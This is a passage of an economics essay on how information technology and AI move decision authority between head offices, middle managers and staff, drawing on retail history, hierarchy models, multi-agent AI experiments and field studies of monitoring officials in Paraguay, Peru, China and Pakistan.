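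Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's retail examples concern everyday decisions. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters that forecast customer traffic and set each store's baking schedule, range of cookies, staffing and timing of free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said the company had removed decision-making from the stores and that managers were there to execute the plan.

Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 a system automatically generated each store's replenishment orders. Category managers at headquarters decided which items each store would stock and how much of each.

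Both companies did this decades before today's AI, which suggests that fairly simple software is enough when stores are alike and sales are easy to count. But two well-known successes aren't enough to establish how often such attempts work, or how many chains later gave decisions back to their stores. At Walmart, the authority moved to category managers, who are also intermediaries and presumably know things about their products that the chief executive doesn't.

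The figures on market concentration are weaker evidence because market share does not measure delegation inside a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent, and they cite research linking heavy investment in information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries. Some authority surely moved when chains replaced independent shops, because a shopkeeper who owns the business has residual control and a chain's store manager does not. But a chain that doubled its stores and let each one set its own prices would make the industry more concentrated and its own decisions less centralized.

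Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI then centralize decisions. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, expect centralization at first. They then expect some organizations to stay centralized and others to use AI to return decisions to their staff. Their framework is conceptual, and they present no new data on which path is more common.

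### What head office cannot easily copy

Some local knowledge is hard to record, such as what a store manager reads in a customer's face. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that systems trained on past data can fail in rare situations. They expect both human advantages to shrink, and AI has improved a great deal since they wrote in 2025. Still, rare cases may account for much of an intermediary's value, because stores don't need a regional manager's help on ordinary days.

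Sometimes head office doesn't yet know what it wants. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, an essay in the newsletter Knowledge Problem, describes the same problem with AI agents that buy a household's electricity and charge its car overnight. People often can't state all their preferences beforehand and discover some only when they dislike a result. The essay concludes that AI agents move Hayek's problem to the relationship between people and their agents. A regional manager faces a similar problem when head office tells her to cut costs without hurting service. She has to work out which cuts head office would later regret, and software may have no record to learn that from.

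Head office may also overestimate how accurate its software is. The regional manager can't easily influence a staffing estimate based on checkout data. But if the estimate uses her stores' reports of waiting times, the store managers have the same reason to exaggerate as she had, so Crawford and Sobel's problem recurs one level down. If their exaggeration raises the estimate by 0.1 and nobody notices, head office's average loss at L = 0.3 rises from 0.0075 to 0.0175, and it would have done better to let the regional manager decide.

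Codified knowledge also goes out of date. When head office takes over the cafes in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager loses the part of her incentive, a/2, that came from being able to work alone. Unless coordination makes up for this loss, she has less reason to keep learning about the neighborhood. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may discourage people from investing in their skills, but their model covers only one round, so it doesn't include the need to update old knowledge.

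Suppose instead that software has captured what the regional manager knows and estimates the need to within 0.3, but conditions change and the interval widens by 0.05 a year. After one year, head office should hand the decision back to her. But if she has spent that year carrying out instructions, she may no longer know what is needed. New sales data would slow the software's loss of accuracy, but they cannot show what customers would have bought if the stores had stocked it.

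Local judgments also have the advantage of differing from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted the same way but did not lock onto one road. Similarly, if thirty store managers ask the same AI model where to find temporary staff, they may all call the same agency.

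### One AI agent for everyone or one each

A chain could avoid that by having a single AI agent handle all thirty requests. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this kind of arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four settings where users shared something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue of software changes waiting for release. On average, the single agent did better in every setting, even when the separate agents could message each other.

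The gap between the single agent and the team varied a lot. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent got 64 percent of the best possible value out of the computing budget, and the team got 30 percent. In the release queue, the figures were 92 and 81 percent. In the clinic, the agents had to fit in urgent patients before a deadline and rebook anyone they displaced. The single agent succeeded 84.3 percent of the time and the team 70.5 percent.

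The clinic team often had the information it needed. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80 percent of the patients Opus 5's team failed to book in time. In the computing-budget setting, many agents in large teams did nothing. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82 percent of agents acted in teams of four, but only 25 percent did in teams of sixteen.

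These results support Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's view that coordination can be very valuable, but the teams could get that benefit without handing over their decisions. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to pass urgent patients off to alternatives such as a waiting list, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The team's success rate rose to 95.3 percent, well above what the single agent had achieved without those instructions. In the computing-budget setting, they gave teams of Claude agents a leader instructed to create the most value. With four or eight users, these teams beat the single agent even when the leader could only advise.

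A head office could therefore write good common rules and leave the decisions in the stores. Whoever wrote the rules would still gain authority, because they would decide which patients are urgent or whose computing job matters most. The experiment cannot show whether real store managers would cooperate, because the AI agents had no careers to protect and the simulated users did not exaggerate their needs to get a larger share.

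### When the advantage erodes and when it survives

An intermediary is likely to lose real authority to the center when:

- The center gets its information from checkouts, cameras or other sources that she and her staff do not control.
- That information is unbiased and leaves the center with an uncertainty less than about three and a half times her bias.
- Most cases resemble earlier ones, as in a chain that sells the same cookies everywhere.
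- A decision in one place changes what is best elsewhere, common rules cannot handle this, and the center can consider all the places together.

She is more likely to keep it when:

- The software depends on reports from people who care how the decision turns out.
- The important cases are rare, or the center finds out what it wants only by seeing results.
- Knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people stop renewing it once they no longer decide.
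- Decisions cannot wait for the center. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's extreme example is Mars, where signals from Earth take minutes to arrive, so a rover has to act on its own.
- The law requires a qualified person on the spot, such as a pilot or physician. This protects her formal authority, but she also needs the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

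## How cheaper expertise for subordinates pushes decisions down

The regional manager's authority also depends on what her store managers don't know. When one of them can't work out how to price last season's coats, he calls her, and she in effect sets the price.

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano built a theory of hierarchy around such calls. The theory assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so nobody exaggerates or hides anything. Hierarchies exist in it because knowledge is hard to learn and experts have little time. Workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up, an arrangement economists call *management by exception*. Alfred Sloan of General Motors described his own job this way in 1924, writing that he worked fairly hard, but on exceptions, and that routine details never reached him.

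### Learning or asking

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, give a simplified version of the theory, which fits the retail chain well. Line up everything a store manager might need to know on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most common topics first. Learning the first z of them costs a·z and lets him settle a share F(z) of the problems that come up. He asks the regional manager about the rest. She knows every topic, but a store manager who asked about everything would take up a fraction h of her time, and she costs the chain M in salary and training. The chain wants to keep this cost per store as low as possible:

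a·z + h·M·(1 − F(z))

The first part is the cost of learning, and the second is the cost of asking. The store manager should keep learning until learning the next topic costs as much as it saves in her time.

Suppose learning everything would cost $40,000 a year, the regional manager costs $200,000 a year, and a store that asked her about everything would take a fifth of her time. Suppose also that problems get steadily rarer along the scale, with F(z) = 2z − z².

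| | Topics the store manager learns | Problems he settles himself | Stores per regional manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 75% | 20 |
| Learning costs a quarter less | 63% | 86% | 36 |
| Asking takes a quarter less time | 33% | 56% | 15 |
| Both | 50% | 75% | 27 |

A store manager makes more decisions himself when knowledge gets cheaper, and refers more of them to the regional manager when communication gets cheaper. If both costs fall by the same proportion, he decides as much as before, because his choice depends only on their ratio. If learning gets cheaper for the regional manager too, decisions still move down to the store, because her salary stays the same.

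Easier communication could increase or decrease the number of stores she can oversee, her *span of control*. Each call takes less of her time, but there are more calls. In this example, the extra calls take more time than the shorter calls save, so her span shrinks.

### The ambassador and the nurse

A century ago, ambassadors to distant countries could make decisions even about war and peace, because consulting the government at home took too long. Ministers can now instruct them within minutes, so ambassadors rarely make major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, can now diagnose many complaints that once required a physician, often without the patient seeing a doctor. Bloom and colleagues use this contrast to argue that economists should treat information technology and communication technology separately, because easier access to information let nurses make more decisions, while faster communication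 left ambassadors with fewer.

They tested the idea on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006, interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The researchers averaged the four answers into one score. They counted production workers as autonomous if the workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task, which was true in fewer than 8 percent of firms. A separate commercial database showed which software each firm had.

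Two kinds of software served as proxies for easier access to information. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems combine a company's data on orders, stocks, machines, staff and finance. If a fire shuts down a filter supplier, a plant manager with an ERP system can see which orders are at risk and look for another supplier without calling headquarters. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software does something similar for workers on the factory floor. Intranets, the private networks that connect a company's sites, served as the proxy for easier communication.

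| Technology | Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software | Plant manager's autonomy | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Intranet | Plant manager's autonomy | −0.19 standard deviations |
| Design software | Chance that workers are autonomous | +10 percentage points |
| Intranet | Chance that workers are autonomous | −4 points, not statistically significant |
| Design software | People reporting to the plant manager | +28% |
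| Intranet | People reporting to the plant manager | −2%, not statistically significant |

A difference of 0.19 standard deviations would move a typical plant manager from the middle of the ranking to about the 58th percentile, a noticeable but modest shift. Only about 3 percent of the sample used design software, so the results for it rest on few cases.

The opposite signs count against two other explanations. If headquarters used better technology mainly to check on people it didn't trust, both planning software and intranets should have centralized decisions. If the main benefit were that plants could coordinate with each other, both should have decentralized them. Instead, one moved authority down and the other moved it up. Controlling for plant managers' bonuses hardly changed the estimates.

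Planning software also informs headquarters, but plant managers apparently gained more from being able to solve their own problems than they lost from headquarters seeing more. In a separate survey of German and Polish firms, about three-quarters of IT managers agreed that their system gave top management more and better information, and they rated the benefit to middle managers about the same. Only about a third said top management used the system to send information and directives faster.

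Firms that already trusted their plant managers may simply have bought more planning software. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for influences on each technology's adoption that were unrelated to a firm's organization. For planning software, they used distance from the headquarters of SAP, the market leader, in Walldorf, Germany, because firms nearby tended to adopt more of it. For intranets, they used the price of leased lines in each country, combined with how heavily each industry relies on intranets.

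Both methods gave effects in the same direction as before, but about ten or more times larger. The planning-software estimate comes from only 161 firms, and both instruments predict adoption weakly. Their first-stage F-statistics are roughly 5 and 3, and economists usually want at least 10. The new estimates therefore add some support for the direction of the effects, but hardly any for their size.

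### Which kind of technology is AI?

AI makes it easier for subordinates both to learn and to ask their superiors. A system that explains how to price old stock helps a store manager make that decision himself, as diagnostic tools helped nurses make theirs. But a system that condenses the store's problem into three lines for the regional manager, and sends her answer back as a finished instruction, moves the decision up to her, as the telegraph moved decisions from ambassadors to their governments.

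The same chat window could often either give a subordinate expertise or make it easier to ask head office. Suppose the store manager types in his question about the coats, and the system answers from a policy that head office wrote. He gains expertise if the system explains the reasoning and he is free to choose another price. But if he has to follow the answer, he has in effect asked head office, with almost no effort. The baking schedules that Mrs. Fields sent to its stores worked in this second way, which may be why they took decisions away from store managers, while planning software gave decisions to plant managers.

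AI can also solve problems in workers' place. Bloom and colleagues show that if a machine handles the most common problems, workers make fewer decisions, even though no decisions move up to their managers. In the pricing example, a system that dealt with the first 30 percent of topics would settle 51 percent of all problems. The store manager would still send the same 25 percent up, but the share he settles himself would drop from 75 to 24 percent.

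### AI that advises and AI that does the work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds both uses to Garicano's theory and lets people change jobs in response. In the model, people differ in how many problems they can solve. The less knowledgeable become *workers*, who take on tasks and ask for help when stuck, and the more knowledgeable become *solvers*, who help them. Firms can rent as many copies of one AI system as they like at the market price. A *non-autonomous* AI can only advise. An *autonomous* AI can also take on tasks as a worker and pass the problems it can't solve to a human.

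Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with an example in which people are spread evenly over a knowledge scale from 0 to 1, and each request for help takes half the time a solver could have spent on a task. They consider one AI that can solve 42.5 percent of problems and one that can solve 85 percent. Solving the model for these values gives the following results, with pay measured in solved problems.

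| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Share of people who are solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 24% |
| Basic AI, only advises | 0.43 | 1.56 | 19% |
| Basic AI, also does the work | 0.27 | 2.00 | 47% |
| Advanced AI, only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 2% |
| Advanced AI, also does the work | 0.43 | 2.00 | 15% |

AI that only gives advice helps the people who know least, who no longer need a human expert. When the AI is advanced, the experts have hardly anyone left to help, as with the regional manager whose store managers have stopped calling for advice.

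Basic AI that does the work itself has the opposite effect. It competes with the least knowledgeable people for routine tasks, and the best experts move to supervising AI agents, so human workers get help from people who know less. Many former workers also become solvers. Ide and Talamàs mention reports that are consistent with both changes. Junior lawyers who no longer have to review documents now spend their time on clients and legal analysis, while junior analysts at investment banks have become more distant from senior partners.

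Once autonomous AI is advanced, fewer people handle exceptions than before AI existed. In the example, the most knowledgeable 5 percent each oversee about 13 AI agents and handle the problems those agents can't solve. The least knowledgeable do better than they did without AI, but much worse than they would with AI that only gives advice. Total output is higher if AI can work by itself, so a government that restricted it to giving advice would reduce output but increase equality.

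In this model, people decide the problems they solve, so the number of solvers is some evidence about authority, which is not the same as pay or output. As autonomous AI improves, the number of people who decide the hard problems first doubles, then falls below its starting level. AI agents can now complete a growing share of freelance projects by themselves, so limiting AI to advice is increasingly a choice for the deployer or regulator.

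Two simplifications in Ide and Talamàs's model matter for this conclusion. Competition gives every firm the same AI on the same terms, so no supplier or deployer can use it to control anyone. The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so an AI with more knowledge than a person can do everything that person can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the single scale and lets AI be better on one dimension and people on another. Neither can then replace the other, and together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone. A store manager who knows the neighborhood might correct a system that is better at pricing, and the final decision need not go to whichever has more knowledge overall.

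### What customer support staff gained and gave away

The best-known field evidence on AI advice comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support staff at a large software company as it gradually introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies, which staff could edit or ignore. Staff with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average.

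Less skilled and less experienced staff gained the most, at 30 percent. Staff with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomized experiment at Alibaba, found a similar pattern. Staff with the lowest ratings beforehand improved their customer ratings the most, while the rate at which customers came back with their problems hardly changed.

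This looks like the case Garicano describes, in which knowledge becomes easier to acquire. Customers at the software company also asked for a supervisor less often, which suggests that staff settled more cases without one. Staff also learned from using the assistant. When a technical fault stopped it from working, those who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely.

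The same figures look less favorable for the best staff. Novices began to write more like them, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues take as a sign that the system had picked up what top performers do and passed it on. An expert who used to be hard to replace now works beside newcomers who get much of the same skill from a system the company controls. The expert has less to bargain with, like the cafe managers whose local knowledge head office could record. The study has no data on wages, so it doesn't show whether top performers lost anything by this.

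The top performers also followed the assistant more and more, although its suggestions made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best people contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the system may be worse at new problems. The assistant helped most with fairly rare problems, which staff had seldom met but which appeared in its training data often enough for it to learn the answers. It could learn those answers only because people had already solved the problems a few times.

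An AI assistant can help a novice support agent handle more chats without giving the agent more authority. If the novice now knows which customers deserve a refund but still needs approval to give one, only the supervisor's workload has changed. If the supervisor starts approving these refunds without reviewing them, real authority has shifted to the novice, or perhaps to the AI assistant advising the novice.

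### Have firms become flatter?

Many companies say they are cutting management because of AI, or are cutting it while they adopt AI. *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* (Nolan, 2025) describes Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey removing layers of middle managers, merging departments and using AI agents for routine work. *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) cites figures from the consulting firm Korn Ferry, in which about 41 percent of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. But companies can have other reasons to remove managers, such as falling sales or earlier overhiring, and AI is a more flattering explanation.

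Studies of hierarchies have found movement in both directions. *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) used the online résumés of 7 million employees to work out the number of layers in more than 3,100 listed American firms. Firms averaged ten layers and had fewer after they adopted AI. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, an earlier study with data from before generative AI, also linked investment in AI to flatter firms, with more junior staff and smaller shares of middle managers and senior people.

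Between 2014 and 2021, however, Italian firms added layers of managers after investing in technologies such as cloud computing, big data analytics and connected devices, and each manager supervised fewer people, compared with firms that did not invest. *Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies* (Pieri, Tariq and Vatiero, 2026) explains this with Garicano's theory. New tools make information flow better, but managers and staff first have to learn to use them, and a manager who is learning can't oversee as many people. In firms that also bought robots, though, each manager supervised more people.

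The Italian study did not cover generative AI, which takes much less training to use than the technologies it examined, so the American results are probably a better guide to the effects of chatbots and AI agents. But the Italian firms show that new information technology doesn't automatically flatten an organization.

None of these three measures of hierarchy shows who makes which decisions, which Bloom and colleagues recorded in their interviews. If the retail chain dismissed all its regional managers, their decisions might pass to store managers with an AI adviser, to head office with better data, or to a pricing system. An analyst reading résumés would see one fewer layer in each case. Wider spans do make people further down more likely to gain some authority, because an overloaded superior checks less, but only if software doesn't do the checking for her.

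Researchers have built several models to predict the long-run effect on hierarchies, but nobody has tested them on firms yet. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) predicts that as generative AI improves, firms will employ fewer but more knowledgeable workers, and each manager will gradually supervise more people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that hierarchies become flatter if a firm using AI can remove a layer without raising its costs. That condition already assumes most of the conclusion, so the result gives little indication of which firms will meet it.

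Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, suggests that flattening might stop because AI can reduce only part of the time a manager spends on each subordinate. AI can reduce the time spent on routine coordination, but the manager still has to make consequential decisions that nobody can easily test first. For example, an editor can let AI draft the routine news but still has to decide whether to run a contested story.

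Suppose each subordinate takes 10 percent of a manager's time, with 8 points going to routine work and 2 to decisions like the editor's. The manager can oversee ten people. If AI halves the routine work, the manager can oversee almost 17, and if AI removes it completely, 50. In Farach's formula, an organization with 10,000 workers would then need three layers instead of four, and better coordination software could not reduce the number of layers further. If those 2 points also disappeared, there would be no limit to how many people one manager could direct.

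Farach assumes this minimum and does not estimate it. The minimum could shrink if AI made it easy to try alternatives before committing to one, or if managers started approving the AI's choice on contested stories too.

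## What monitoring technology did to officials and supervisors

Governments tracked their staff with phones, sensors and online forms well before generative AI, and economists have studied several of these projects closely. The technology was simpler than today's, but unlike the players in most laboratory games, the officials had careers to protect and colleagues to look after. These studies therefore provide some of the best evidence on how intermediaries react when their superiors can suddenly see more.

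### What supervisors knew about their staff

In 2014 Paraguay's government began giving GPS-enabled cell phones to its farm advisers, who drive to villages to help farmers with crops, prices and contacts. Each adviser serves about 80 farmers, and supervisors in town couldn't easily tell which advisers had spent the day on farms. With the phones, supervisors could see where their advisers were, how long they stayed and what they recorded doing there.

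Before this rollout, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, took the unusual step of asking the supervisor in every office with at least two permanent advisers which half should get phones, given that the aim was to make advisers work harder. For the main comparison, they ignored those choices and used a lottery, giving phones to every adviser in some offices and to nobody in others. This let them compare chosen advisers with and without phones, and do the same for the advisers whom supervisors had passed over. To measure effort, they phoned farmers and asked whether the adviser had visited in the past week.

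Without phones, 27 percent of farmers had received a visit. The phones raised that share by 6 percentage points on average, and visits did not get noticeably shorter. Supervisors also serve farmers of their own, and supervisors who received phones did not visit those farmers more often. So the advisers probably worked harder because their supervisors could watch them, not because the phones made their work easier.

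The whole gain came from the advisers whom supervisors had picked. Dal Bó and colleagues report that visits rose by 15.4 points among these advisers and fell by 3.6 points among the rest, a drop small enough to be chance. Their regression estimates appear to make 15 points the gap between the two groups, in which case the chosen advisers gained about 12. Either way, the supervisors chose well, evidently because working beside the advisers had taught them who would respond to being watched.

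Dal Bó and colleagues could not work out how the supervisors chose advisers. The researchers had data on each adviser's age, sex, marital status, party, distance from farmers, and scores on a memory test and a personality questionnaire, but these explained little of the supervisors' choices. Choices based on those traits alone would have been only slightly better than a lottery, so most of the supervisors' informational advantage came from knowledge that a ministry would struggle to collect.

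Supervisors may have had other motives too. All but one of the supervisors in the larger offices belonged to the governing party, and they were less likely to choose advisers from their own party for tracking. That could be favoritism, or they may have known that those advisers would respond less to it.

The supervisors received the phones' tracking data and so gained control over their advisers. The ministry still depended on the supervisors to use the data, so the phones did not displace them.

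### When a ministry can do without that knowledge

The ministry might not have needed the supervisors' advice on who should get a phone. Dal Bó and colleagues used their results to estimate what several ways of choosing advisers would have achieved. In the most sophisticated one, the ministry first runs a small experiment to find out which recorded traits go with a strong response to monitoring, then gives phones to the advisers with those traits.

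| Who chooses the advisers | Advisers with phones | Extra visits, averaged over all advisers | Extra visits per adviser with a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75% | 4.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Supervisors | 75% | 7.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Ministry, using experimental data | 70% | 9.0 points | 12.9 points |
| Nobody, since everyone gets one | 100% | 6.4 points | 6.4 points |

The last column divides the gain by the share of advisers with phones. Giving every adviser a phone is worse than choosing the recipients well, because some people seem to work less when watched. Dal Bó and colleagues mention a study of truck drivers in Liberia in which a tracking device lowered the productivity of those who were already motivated.

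The ministry chooses better than the supervisors here even though it doesn't learn what they know about their staff, because it knows how advisers with particular traits responded to a phone. For example, advisers who did worse on the memory test responded more strongly, but supervisors were not especially likely to pick them. Even a cruder method, which gave phones to the advisers whose traits predicted the fewest visits, beat the supervisors at almost every scale, though giving phones to the advisers with the longest drives did not.

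This part of the Paraguayan result applies most directly to AI. Even if an intermediary's knowledge can't be written down, the center may not need that knowledge if it can measure outcomes and find its own way to predict them. Dal Bó and colleagues expect the case for decentralizing to weaken as information technology improves. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite for planning software, but that software helped plant managers solve their own problems, whereas the ministry's data would help only the ministry.

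The 9-point estimate is probably too high, though. Dal Bó and colleagues used the same 94 advisers to build the ministry's method and to test it. A method built that way fits some chance features of the sample and does worse on new staff, perhaps by enough to erase its 1.3-point lead over the supervisors. The ministry never tried the method. Choosing who gets a phone is also a single yes-or-no decision with results that appear within weeks, unlike most other decisions supervisors make.

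J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the experiment, reports in its summary, *Using GPS-enabled Cellphones to Monitor Agricultural Extension Agents in Paraguay*, that the results impressed the Ministry of Planning. The summary says the ministry moved monitoring resources from the Ministry of Agriculture to its own programs and began using the technology in all its social programs with field staff. So some authority did move, from one ministry to another that wanted the tool more.

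### When an agency overrode its managers

Peru's environmental enforcement agency went further and took away its team leaders' long-standing power to decide which legal analyst got which case. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog of cases against companies, and a case lapses if the agency takes too long over it. It built an algorithm to assign the cases instead, partly to even out workloads and partly to deal with urgent cases first.

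*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested case assignment by algorithm on 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. A lottery determined which analysts got their cases from the algorithm and which from their managers. This recent field experiment comes close to testing AI supervision of public staff, although the algorithm did not learn from data. It searched for the assignment with the highest projected output, using processing times and capacity limits that the agency had set.

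Analysts whose managers chose their cases finished about 40 percent of them on time. The rate was about 5 percentage points lower for analysts who worked from the algorithm's lists. Fines, appeals and appeal outcomes were about the same in both groups, so the managers' analysts had not simply been rushing. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm broke up those matches.

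The agency also showed the algorithm's suggested completion dates on some cases, again at random. These dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly where a manager had assigned the case. The software therefore helped the agency when it supported analysts' planning but hurt it when it made the manager's decision.

The algorithm lacked important information about the analysts. When the agency ran it, 34 of the 104 analysts on the list had not yet joined, so nobody could have entered their strengths. Even for the others, it had no data on how well they wrote, how well they knew a sector's case law, or how reliable they were near a deadline. A current language model could probably judge the first two from an analyst's old drafts, and the agency's records should contain some evidence on the third. With such data, AI might match cases to people better than the managers did. But the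 agency took the decision back from the managers while its own information was still too rough, and other agencies will presumably make the same mistake with better software.

Ferreira and Cermeño León cite research on tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India as further evidence, beyond the Peruvian result, that reducing human discretion can worsen performance. As Dal Bó and colleagues describe the Indian case, extra inspections at random did not significantly reduce pollution compared with fewer inspections of factories that inspectors chose themselves.

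### Figures that local officials controlled

A supervisor in Paraguay knew things that nobody had written down. Chinese city officials had a different advantage, because they kept the records that the central government used to judge them.

Until about 2012, local environmental bureaus measured air pollution and sent the results to the central government, which did not check them. Pollution targets affected local leaders' promotions, so they had a reason to make the air look clean. They could leave out the dirtiest hours and days, or report a lower number. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, found signs of this in data from 2001 to 2010. About half of the cities reported dubious levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) around the cut-off below which a day counted as a "blue-sky day".

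The central government then automated the system, with a deadline of early 2013 for one group of cities and early 2014 for another. Stations now sent their readings to the central government in real time, and the public could follow them on websites and phone apps. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) identified the day each of 123 cities automated its air-monitoring stations, 654 in all, and compared reported pollution just before and after. Automating the stations would not make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in reported pollution points to earlier manipulation. Reported pollution jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter, equal to 35 percent of the average level reported after automation. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor weather conditions showed a similar jump.

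The jump in reported pollution was larger still, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that automated exactly on the deadline. Cities that automated earlier could choose when to do so, and a mayor with something to hide might have picked a season when the air was about to improve. Greenstone and colleagues also used satellite and weather data to estimate that the true average before automation was 29 percent above the reported one.

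Only some cities cheated. Of the 74 cities with records complete enough to examine separately, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, and in 12 it was greater than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more. The share of civil servants convicted, a measure of local corruption, was a weak predictor of under-reporting. Officials seem to have falsified mainly PM10, which mattered for their careers because it determined the official pollution index more than 90 percent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent after automation, and sulfur dioxide showed no clear change.

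The central government had the formal authority to reward or punish local leaders, but the leaders supplied the evidence. This gave them considerable real authority over their own evaluations and over how much pollution their cities would tolerate. They lost control of the figures in a day, once the central government had a direct connection to existing instruments, which required no AI. Central authorities can probably remove an advantage most easily when it depends on controlling a record.

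Residents had not known how bad the pollution was either. Online searches for face masks tripled as soon as a city automated its pollution monitoring, although news coverage of pollution increased at the same time and may explain part of the rise.

The Chinese system already raises an alert when nearby stations give inconsistent readings. AI could extend this sort of check beyond numbers, because software can now look for similar inconsistencies in inspection reports, case notes or hospital records, which officials still write themselves. But even with better data, some decisions stayed with city leaders rather than the center. They could still decide how strictly to treat the factories, and they soon found new ways to influence the readings.

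### How cities got around the monitors

Automation stopped officials from editing pollution figures on the way to the capital, but they could still interfere with the air that reached the sensors. Some sprayed water near monitoring stations to lower the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes taking it out when the readings became suspiciously low and putting it back when pollution rose.

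In 2016 the central government responded by taking control of the stations from local governments. It hired six private firms to run them and paid all the operating costs itself. It assigned each firm cities scattered across several provinces so that the firms would be less likely to form close ties with local officials. City governments could no longer access the equipment, but they could still do business with the firms.

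In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) looked at the other contracts that cities gave these six firms, generally for extra monitoring in industrial zones and less urban areas. Before the reform, the chance that a city had signed a contract with a given firm in a given quarter was 12.5 percent. After it, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's own monitors than for the other five. The extra increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were still young enough for another promotion.

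After a city signed such a contract, the stations recorded less pollution, but satellites recorded no change. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that the collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from the 2016 reform in these cities. At the upper end of that range, a city would have been better off without the reform.

The monitors also influenced which factories got punished. Local authorities took fewer actions over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometers of a station and more against distant ones, even though the distant ones tended to be smaller and cleaner.

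This evidence does not prove wrongdoing, because cities chose whether to sign the contracts, more polluted cities signed more of them, and satellites measure pollution near the ground much less precisely than stations do. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why a mayor's age would affect who gets a contract for air monitors.

An AI system that monitors officials will also need a company to run it, and that company may want other contracts from the offices it monitors. The government could forbid such contracts, although Fisman and colleagues suspect that fewer firms would then bid for the monitoring. Another protection is to compare the monitor's figures with a source that local officials can't influence, as the researchers did with satellite data. AI makes such comparisons cheaper, but many government services, such as counseling or school inspection, have no comparable independent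 source.

Staff can also resist more quietly by working less. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly introduced digital surveillance among workers in an online labor market. On average, it had no significant effect on performance, but output fell when employers did not explain its presence or absence in terms of the worker's own performance. These workers were not officials, and an online worker is easier to replace than a tax inspector, so a government might see more of this resistance, or at least have more trouble stopping it.

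### When the overseer is the problem

So far the people doing the watching have mostly wanted better performance. In Punjab, Pakistan, the overseers were often part of the trouble.

Each government office there has an officer who buys supplies such as printing paper and cleaning products. The local branch of the Accountant General, a federal agency, has to approve each purchase before the vendor is paid. It can ask for more documents and delay approval. Officers were much more likely to tell researchers that incomplete paperwork would severely damage their careers than that overpaying would.

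For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with about 600 of these officers and more than 20,000 purchases. One group got more autonomy. They could spend a cash balance of about $1,000 without prior approval, and for everything else the overseer was supposed to ask only for documents on a fixed list. A second group competed for bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary, which a committee awarded based on value for money. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

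Officers with more autonomy paid about 9 percent less for the same goods. Those with bonuses alone paid 3 percent less, a difference that could be due to chance. Detailed descriptions of every item and in-person checks of some showed that the goods were no worse in either group.

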